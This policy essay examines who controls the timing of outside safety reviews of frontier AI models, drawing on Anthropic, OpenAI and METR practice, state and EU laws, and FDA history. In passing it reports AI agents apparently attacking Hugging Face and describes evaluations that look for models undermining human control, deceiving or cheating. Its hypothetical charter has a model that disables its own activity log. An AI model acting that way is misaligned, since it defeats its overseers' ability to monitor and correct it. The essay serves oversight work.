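A developer could fairly easily shift the date of a review triggered by effective compute. Chips are easy to count, but the developer itself estimates the adjustment for better methods. Suppose a new model uses twice as much computing power as the last one. If the developer estimates that its methods have become 1.5 times as efficient, effective compute has tripled, and a rule that requires tests after a fourfold increase does not yet apply. If it estimates 2.5 times, effective compute has grown fivefold and tests are due. A developer that already had a worrying score could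 favour the lower estimate, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

The numerical rules have mostly disappeared. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the factor of four but doubled its time limit to six months, and its 2026 policy relies on regular reports instead. OpenAI dropped the doubling rule when it rewrote its framework in April 2025. The new version applied mainly to models the company planned to release, and to some powerful systems for internal use. In later versions of its framework, Google DeepMind promises regular evaluations but doesn't give a multiple.

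One likely reason is that training compute became a poorer guide to what a model can do. AISI's hacking tests showed that a larger token budget lets a model complete much longer tasks without further training, a gain that a rule based on training compute would miss. Developers also now produce several models from similar foundations in quick succession, so a new generation no longer always comes with a large jump in compute.

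AISI has a broader list of occasions for testing. It includes a model beating the previous best score on general benchmarks, either during training or after release. It also includes significant changes to a released system, such as new tools or a longer context window, and outside developments, such as a newly discovered way around safeguards. The benchmark trigger is closer to an event-driven interim analysis than a compute rule is, because it depends on how the model performs. But someone has to run the benchmarks before anyone knows that the more resource-intensive tests are due. During training, the developer runs them, sees the score first and decides whom to tell.

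### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's 2026 policy took effect in February and centers on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers from its models as a group. The company is supposed to publish these reports every three to six months, and it published reports in February and August.

The August report covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, a date that works like the data cut-off in a trial. METR's outside reviews of two sections took much longer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published on 20 October, 97 days after the cut-off, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) followed on 5 November, 113 days after it.

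In that second review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. By then, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training two newer, unreleased models, one in August or September and the other in September or October. A warning about the July models would have been more useful before those training runs.

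A review scheduled by the calendar does not depend on a launch date, but its findings can still be out of date when it is published. AstraZeneca announced vaccine results from data that were 33 days old, and newer data were already available. An AI company could publish updated figures for its latest model alongside the outside review, so that readers can judge how far the review's conclusions still apply.

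Anthropic can choose the date of a Risk Report after seeing results, within the three-month window that a range of three to six months allows. A company that knew its next model had done badly in tests could publish just before that model was ready. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this in August, but it could easily remove the doubt by announcing the next cut-off date with each report.

The terms of the outside reviews also matter, because a company that can veto a review can block unfavorable findings without postponing it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

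METR's review of the research section was part of a larger project in which it had far more access. The Indian Express reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The work included interviews with employees and informal polls on the company's Slack. Before Claude Opus 5.5 launched in September, METR had 10 business days of access to the model, which it used to study much the same subject (METR, 2026). METR called that evaluation preliminary and based it partly on five research and reasoning tasks. More days with the model alone would not have shown METR how Anthropic's staff were using AI.

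According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about the evidence it could not discuss, but they can use the table to see which evidence that is.

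### Four companies in one window

METR had already tried a review on a fixed calendar earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one period, from 16 February to 16 March. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It assessed each company as a whole and designed the review so that it could be repeated periodically, whatever the companies were releasing.

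Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and supervised AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which private information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report, which came out on 19 May, about two months after the window closed. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned date to notify them, not to seek their approval, but made minor edits in response to their comments.

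No company could easily have moved this review alone, because the other three were in the same window. A shared window also makes it harder for a company to use its launch schedule to avoid disclosure. A company that has just released a model and one that is about to must both show what they are using internally that month.

However, METR let any company leave without public notice until that company had approved the use of its private information. The four named companies are those that stayed, and outsiders cannot tell whether another started and then left. A company with bad results could have withdrawn unnoticed, although it could not have postponed the review. METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that it offered the silent exit partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. Because no law required the companies to take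 part, METR had to offer them some incentive.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic reviews of a whole company look much more promising for assessing misalignment than reviews of a single model at its public release. METR, which runs such reviews, has an interest in this conclusion. The argument is sound for risks that arise inside the company, because a model can cause trouble there months before any customer uses it. It is weaker for misuse by the public, where the final safeguards matter most and somebody has to test them shortly before launch.

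METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026, but there was no public sign of a second round by mid-November. The first review had a fixed window, but the interval before the next was not fixed, and the companies would have to agree to take part again. They now know roughly what such a review finds, so a company that disliked the first result could be slow to agree to the second.

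### Reviews before and during training

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and that a tester with access only to the finished model cannot examine those procedures. Apollo had a stake in the argument because it was about to become an embedded evaluator itself, but OpenAI had already conceded much the same in its system cards for GPT-4.5 and o3.

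OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that a safety case should precede further large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Since the new model does not exist yet, the case has to rely on tests of earlier models, the safeguards around the training run and forecasts of what it will produce.

Requiring a safety case before a large training run fixes the order of events but leaves the date open. The developer can take as long as it likes over the safety case, and the run cannot start until it is finished. The developer also cannot adjust the review in response to the run's results, because there are none yet. A safety case prevents this better than any of the other schemes. The word "large" is a weak point, because unless the rule specifies how to count runs, a developer could avoid a review by dividing one long run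 into several shorter ones or continuing an approved run beyond its original length. Holding the review before the run also does not make it more independent if the developer approves its own safety case.

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company also tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. These signs help it decide whether to continue or modify the run. This resembles a monitoring committee's frequent checks for harm, except that the people who read the data work for the company that wants the run to succeed.

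### The embedded evaluations at OpenAI

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators with employee-level access. By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers this access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that six people could not audit a leading AI company because they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. Reviewing more material takes more time, so even a long stay can be too short when evaluators have broad access.

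OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and names four organisations: Apollo Research and METR, which had tested OpenAI's models before; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, which develops tools for examining what happens inside such models.

| Evaluator | Start | Length | Who sets the scope | Right to more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
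| Apollo Research | Not announced | Four months | Apollo and OpenAI agree on the claims, models and periods | Unconfirmed |
| Goodfire | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unconfirmed |
| METR, misaligned behaviour | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | The assessment covers one agreed training run; METR sets priorities within it | Unconfirmed |
| METR, monitoring | Not settled | Not settled | Still under discussion in November | Not settled |
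| Transluce | Early December 2026 | Six weeks | Agreed with OpenAI, which decides on requests for more access | None in the published terms |

Apollo Research will send a team of six to OpenAI, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will study whether training rewards a model for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo did not say when the work would begin.

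METR has more freedom within a narrower area. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date and decide what to look for. It can sample checkpoints and records from different points in the run to see how behaviour changed. OpenAI acknowledged that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the scope of METR's second assessment was still under discussion.

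Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one evaluator's terms. Transluce staff will work on site and review the tests that OpenAI uses to find deception, manipulation and cheating after training. Six weeks contain 30 weekdays, compared with the 20 business days in AEF-1. But a window that opens in early December includes Christmas and New Year, when the OpenAI staff who could answer questions may well be away.

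Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a fuller assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. According to Infobae, it will also examine how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. The first assessment, which lasts six weeks, is therefore something like a pilot study, and mistakes in planning it should matter less. But OpenAI will have seen Transluce's findings before they settle the details of the second assessment. Embarrassing findings would give OpenAI a reason to delay or narrow the follow-up.

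None of these reviews depends on a launch, but OpenAI may still have been able to influence what period they cover. Apollo has access only to agreed periods, and OpenAI knew how its models had behaved in each period when it took part in that agreement. A developer that had seen problems in July could offer access to August instead. Nobody has claimed that OpenAI did this, and UA.News reports that it agreed not to withhold data merely because they were unfavourable. Even so, choosing the period can have the same effect as choosing the date of a review. METR's assignment is less exposed to this because "the largest run to date" describes only one run, and OpenAI could not easily have substituted one in which the model behaved better. A safer rule for Apollo would be to examine a random sample of weeks.

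### Whether embedded evaluators can stay longer

The earlier inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the only on-site review at OpenAI whose length is known to have changed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit at first had two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

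OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing the extension, but the investigators stayed longer because the company invited them. A company that disliked what it was hearing could have ended the visit after the second day. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral observer, but the lengths of the visits are easy to check.

Transluce has a clearer procedure for disagreements, though it covers access and other conditions and does not mention extra weeks. During the pilot, Transluce can ask for more access. OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

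This committee has influenced release dates before. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Zico Kolter as saying that there were two occasions when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for more data before its final review caused a delay. This came out at a trial involving Altman, and Kolter also said that the company had not pushed back. The site notes that the details of when and why are missing. If his account is right, OpenAI already has a body that can delay a launch while a review continues, which outside testers could not do with GPT-6 Astra. Transluce cannot delay a launch itself, but it can go to people who can.

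Critics were more concerned about access than about dates. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. Apollo may speak to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, wrote that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

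OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. The first point is fair, since a company letting outsiders inspect its most valuable code has reasons to begin cautiously. But Anthropic also had no standards to follow, and METR could conduct interviews and Slack polls there. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, so this first phase does not fulfil the promise.

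Restrictions on access also slow evaluators down. A puzzling result that an evaluator might clear up in ten minutes at an engineer's desk could take days if the evaluator has to request approval, and a six-week window leaves room for few such delays. A log of how long OpenAI takes to answer each request would help outsiders judge how much of the window evaluators could use.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible when publishing a finding would help attackers defeat a safeguard. But it also lets the developer see the results while influencing when everyone else gets them. A fixed maximum delay, agreed before the work starts, would protect users without letting the company postpone publication indefinitely.

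OpenAI calls the November agreements a first phase. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That accord is voluntary, so OpenAI could end or reschedule later phases without breaking any law.

### What the law fixes

Legislators have mostly set dates for reports. They have done much less to guarantee the time in which somebody produces the evidence.

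| Law or code | Minimum testing window | Reporting dates | Interval for outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | None; 20 business days is an example | A report by the time of release, with updates at least every six months for the most capable models | None |
| California's SB 53 | None | A report at or before release; summaries of risks from internal use every three months by default | None |
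| New York's RAISE Act | None | Safety incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose very large-scale risks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet those duties, which includes giving evaluators adequate time. The 20 business days often linked to the Code are an example, not a minimum. A developer that allowed five days would not automatically be in breach, but it would have to explain why five were adequate.

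The code also revives the compute trigger in a looser form. Companies are to run lighter evaluations during development, at points they define in advance using measures such as time, training compute or stage of development. Each company chooses its own points, so it can still set them far apart. But once it has written them into the framework it gives to the EU's AI Office, moving one after a bad result would leave a record. This is close to what a trial charter does, and it is the best protection in any of these laws against a developer changing its schedule in response to results.

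The AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training, or once the company knows that it will. The law counts raw operations, with no adjustment for better methods, so developers have much less room to dispute whether a model has reached a threshold than they had under the early frameworks. However, the threshold does not change as methods improve, so an efficient model could be dangerous and still fall below it.

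California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and release a report on each new frontier model no later than its launch. The report is release-driven, so a developer that moves a launch forward by a month also moves the report's deadline forward, and nothing in the law prevents it from cutting tests to meet it.

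SB 53 also requires the company to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. The company could therefore choose a slower timetable at the outset, but it would have to tell the state before departing from it. The rule covers the period before a launch, when much of the danger from misaligned agents may arise. It does not require new tests each quarter, so a summary could repeat old results.

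New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has happened. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are fully event-driven, since they start with something the developer did not plan. But the developer can still influence how soon it looks closely enough to call something an incident. OpenAI took until 20 July to establish that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, so a deadline that runs from the company's own determination would not have started until then.

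## Whether reviewers should control their own timing

Existing laws mostly let an AI developer choose how long outsiders may test a model before its launch. Legislators or companies could instead guarantee a minimum testing window, tie reviews to agreed events, let reviewers add time, or have a regulator approve each launch. The table shows how each arrangement divides control over timing.

| Arrangement | Who sets the timetable | Can reviewers get more time? | Who decides on the launch |
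|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's date | The developer | If the developer agrees | The developer |
| Minimum window | A contract, code or law | Beyond the minimum, only if the developer agrees | The developer |
| Triggers in a charter | Developer and reviewers, before testing starts | If an agreed event occurs | The developer |
| Reviewer control | The reviewers | Yes | The developer, once the review ends |
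| Regulator's clock | The law | If the law allows it | The regulator |

### Who supports each arrangement

The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. A company's own teams assess what a model can do and then how well its safeguards work, and outsiders support them "where appropriate". A company that decides whether outside testing is appropriate will usually also decide when it happens. The best argument for this arrangement is that developers know their own models and can start testing them months before anyone else.

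Some researchers want outside evaluators to have more time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so OpenAI is not the only company to give testers little time. They write that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They also read the EU's Code of Practice as requiring at least 20 business days for most evaluations, although the code gives that figure only as an example.

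Evaluators have claimed more control over their methods than over their timing. SecureBio decides how it tests a model, writes its own public report, and does not let developers redact results because they are unfavourable. It promises to disclose when it had too little time, how long it had, and how this affected its judgement of the risk. Disclosure is useful to readers, but it did not get SecureBio more than four days with GPT-6 Astra.

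Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose timing reviews according to how quickly the thing under review changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year and review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occurred. Software would monitor day-to-day changes in a model's behaviour. An auditor's conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work.

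Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors some of the power to add time. Auditors would have adequate time for all their work and could change its scope as problems emerged. If the company resisted a request for access, an independent mediator would settle the dispute quickly so that it did not delay the audit.

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for a regulator based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission to train a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for a legal launch, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer could launch the model only after the regulator had checked the results. The report cites the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who had publicly supported approval rules of some kind.

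### The conflict of interest

A developer earns money by launching a model and loses money each week it waits. If the model later causes harm, much of that harm falls on other people. When the developer also sets the length of the review, it decides how much time others have to find reasons against the launch. This matters even if everyone at the company is honest. Managers who believe a model is safe will see little point in another week of tests, and a short review gives them few reasons to change their minds.

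Unlike a trial's sponsor, an AI developer cannot stay blind to the results, because it needs them to build the model. If knowing the results makes it dangerous to control the dates, the developer should lose the power to shorten a review once testing has begun.

Reviewers who controlled their own timing might use that power too little. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its use of AI products without paying the full computing cost, give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

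A tester with a right to ten more days might not ask for them, fearing that the developer would choose a more accommodating group next time. The right would be more useful if the developer had to keep the same testers for several launches, or if someone else chose them. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies pick their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

### What delay costs

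Delaying a model's release also delays its benefits to the public. A new model may help engineers find software weaknesses before attackers do, or replace an older model that is easier to misuse.

Whether an extension is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to have a serious undiscovered fault, how likely the extra time is to reveal it, and how much harm this would prevent. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a fault and the extension would find it half the time. The extension then prevents the harm in one case out of 200, so the harm has to be more than 200 times as large as the benefit lost by waiting. If testers have already seen a worrying sign that raises the chance of a fault to 20%, the harm only has to be more than ten times as large. Reviewers should therefore need a specific reason to extend a review, and a general wish to be careful should be considered when the original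 window is set.

Developers can reduce the downsides of waiting by releasing a model in stages. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of several checkpoints before that date, but SecureBio tested the biology safeguards only afterwards. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. Testers can therefore still learn something important between a limited release and a general one. The safeguards may have been adequate for the first group, since OpenAI might reasonably allow trusted customers more than the public.

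Security fixes are more urgent. If a model already in use has a known weakness, every day of review leaves its users exposed. A fix should be able to skip the queue as long as the developer does not bundle it with new abilities.

A careful developer may also lose customers to a rival that does not wait, leaving the public using the less thoroughly tested model. This is a serious objection to a promise one company makes on its own, but a much weaker one to a rule that covers every developer. A national law, however, may not reach foreign competitors.

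A fixed window is also less disruptive than it seems, because developers can plan around it. A company that launches a model every two months can keep that pace with a four-week review. If its testers used to have one week, each model arrives three weeks later. An unexpected extension is more disruptive, since the company may have already reserved computing power and told customers the release date.

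Another objection is that reviewers do not suffer the harms of delay. People will blame a reviewer who misses a dangerous fault, but few will notice the benefits they missed because a sound model was a month late. Medicine deals with this partly by giving the monitoring committee evidence of both benefit and harm. When a committee is considering whether to stop a trial for harm, the FDA wants it to see how well the treatment is working too.

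The FDA also describes separate safety reviewers who look for particular harms, often across several trials, and should not see the data on benefits. They mostly decide whether to recommend that the sponsor report a possible risk. A committee may need stronger evidence to recommend stopping a trial.

Most outside AI testers resemble these safety reviewers. SecureBio, for example, measures whether a model could help someone misuse biology, but has no particular knowledge of how much good the model would do. Testers like these should be free to report a worrying result immediately, on fairly weak evidence, and to delay a launch briefly while they check it. A body that also has information about the benefits should decide on any longer delay.

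Without a limit, a review might never end, because a tester can always think of one more test. Unlimited extensions would in effect let testers veto the product, though no legislature had chosen them for that role. A charter can prevent this by allowing one extension of a fixed length. When the extension ends, the developer decides what to do, and the testers publish any disagreement.

Longer reviews also reduce the number of models testers can review. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. A team that spends five business days on each model could in theory test 52 a year, but only 13 if it spends 20 days on each. Charnock and colleagues suggest that limited access may be enough for minor updates. A similar rule for time would reserve long reviews for models with substantially new abilities.

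They also warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day window that testers examine a version the public will never use. A longer window therefore needs a rule for repeating tests after a change.

### Trial monitoring or drug approval

A trial's monitoring committee reviews data on people who are already receiving a treatment. Evidence accumulates as they recover or fall ill, but some of them are getting the worse treatment while the committee waits for more. AI testers usually examine a nearly finished product before most people can use it. Delaying the launch protects the public from any faults, but it produces no new evidence unless the testers do more work. We can therefore learn little from trials about how long a launch should wait.

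Drug approval is closer in this respect, and its history shows how much it matters what happens when the reviewer runs out of time. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required companies to submit evidence of safety. *Certified Safe* recounts that the law gave FDA 60 days to deny a drug, and if FDA did not act in time, the company could start selling it. Amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and required FDA's approval before a drug could be sold.

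The FDA reviewed thalidomide under the 60-day rule. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, repeatedly found the company's application incomplete, and each time the 60 days began again. The drug was still not on sale in the United States when doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. In effect, Kelsey could extend her own review as often as she could give a reason, and she used that power well. But people remember this case because the drug was dangerous. They are unlikely to remember a reviewer who delayed a safe and useful drug for a year, so we can't judge from this case whether reviewers use such a power well on average.

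A drug company finishes its trials before it applies for approval, and FDA spends the review period examining the results. AI testers, however, have to produce much of their evidence during the review window, and they have fewer agreed standards to apply. The main obstacles that *Certified Safe* lists to its own proposal include specifying what a safe model must do and designing reliable experiments that could show it. Until someone does this, a regulator could delay a launch but would often struggle to say what the developer had to prove to end the delay. A regulator with an official deadline may also rush its decisions, as Carpenter suspected FDA had.

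Neither drug approval nor a launch review protects people who are exposed earlier. According to *Certified Safe*, thalidomide caused 17 abnormal births in the United States although FDA had not approved it, because the manufacturer had given samples to American doctors to try on their patients. AI companies also use new models internally before launch, and OpenAI accepts that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions "applies to both internal development and external deployment". For this period, a trial's monitoring committee is a better comparison than drug approval, because the model is already acting in the world, evidence about its behaviour is accumulating, and someone independent could recommend that the company restrict or suspend its use.

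The launch review matters most when the developer cannot reverse the launch. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, though this does not undo any harm already done. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, so nobody can recall every copy. In 1937 FDA needed nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve what was left of the poisonous medicine, which was much harder to copy than a file. Testers also need longer with such models because users will be able to train them further, and the testers should try this themselves before the launch.

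### Free choice or advance commitment

Even the few trials that let the committee choose its dates set some limits. The coArtHA investigators fixed the first analysis in advance, and the haemorrhoid trial's planners stated how many interim looks they expected. Trial practice on the whole, like FDA's draft guidance on charters, supports committing to a schedule in advance, with a right to more looks.

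The statistical reason for committing to a schedule in advance applies only weakly to AI testers, because they are looking for harm rather than benefit. Extra looks may raise more false alarms, which take time to investigate. The main reasons to set the length of a launch review in advance are that the developer can plan around it and cannot cut it short because of what the testers have found. Both reasons justify holding the developer firmly to the agreed minimum, but neither rules out giving the testers a limited extension if the developer knew from the start how long it could be.

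### A charter with dates

Suppose that a developer and an outside testing group sign a charter in February 2027. It has five rules:

1. The testers have 20 business days, starting when they get working access to a near-final checkpoint. Days on which their access fails do not count.
2. The testers deliver their findings by the last day. The developer then spends three business days studying them before it may launch.
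3. If the developer makes a material change to the model or its safeguards, the testers have five business days to repeat the affected tests.
4. The testers may extend the window once, by 10 business days. They must state in writing what they have found, what they will do next and what result would resolve their concern.
5. In an emergency, the developer may release a security fix for a model already in use before the testers have reviewed it. The fix must add no new abilities, and the board's safety committee must agree. The testers then review it within 20 business days.

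FDA recommends that committees in adaptive trials discuss hypothetical scenarios with the sponsor during trial design. The developer and the testers could do the same with invented test results to check whether they interpret the rules the same way.

The table follows the charter through two versions of the same spring.

| Date in 2027 | Clean result | Late finding |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 April | Testing begins | Testing begins |
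| Wednesday 28 April | Testers finish reading transcripts | Testers see the model switch off its activity log in 3 of 60 long runs |
| Thursday 29 April | Testers write up their findings | Testers extend the window and give their reasons |
| Friday 30 April | Testers deliver their findings | The original window ends |
| Thursday 6 May | Earliest launch | Testers repeat the runs |
| Friday 7 May | | Testers confirm the fault |
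| Tuesday 11 May | | Developer supplies a retrained model, and the retest begins |
| Friday 14 May | | The extension ends |
| Monday 17 May | | The retest ends without a failure |
| Friday 21 May | | Earliest launch |

In February, the developer can plan to launch on 6 May, provided the checkpoint is ready by 5 April and the result is clean. If the checkpoint is a week late, the earliest launch moves to 13 May. In a release-driven review, the testers would probably have had one week less instead.

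In the other version, the testers do not yet know on 28 April what they have found. Three failures in 60 runs is a rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%, or the logging software could be faulty. Their written reasons say that they will rebuild the software, do 600 more runs, and drop the concern if the log shows no further failures. The log does show further failures, and the transcripts confirm that the model caused them.

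The developer retrains the model, which is a material change. The testers retest it on new tasks in case it has only learned to pass the old ones. After 600 runs without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such tasks is below about 0.5%. That is a large improvement, but it could still mean thousands of failures among millions of users, so the developer would need to keep monitoring the model after launch.

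The finding delays the launch by 15 days. The developer could instead have refused to retrain the model, waited for the extension to end on 14 May and launched on 20 May, with the testers' objection on the public record. The repaired model is ready only one day after that, so the retest rule gives the developer hardly any reason to skip the repair. If the window had been five business days, the testers would have finished on 9 April and might never have seen the fault.

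The charter would work less well if the testers found a second serious fault on 13 May. They would have used their only extension, and could only publish the finding or take it to the board's safety committee. The charter could let that committee grant more time, since it hears about the benefits of the launch as well as the risks. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the charter should also forbid a launch until the committee had ruled on any unresolved serious finding.

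A developer could also abuse the retest rule by starting the 20 days with an unfinished checkpoint and replacing it near the end with a much more capable model, which the testers would then have only five days to examine. To prevent this, the charter could require the whole window to restart if the new version scored above an agreed level on a set of standard tests. Choosing that level would be difficult because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, there is no consensus yet on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review.

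The charter also does not address internal use. In the second version, the developer's employees might have been working since March with a model that sometimes switched off its own log. On 28 April, a day before they send their written reasons, the testers should therefore tell the developer what they have seen, so that it can restrict internal use of the model while the testers find out what is wrong.
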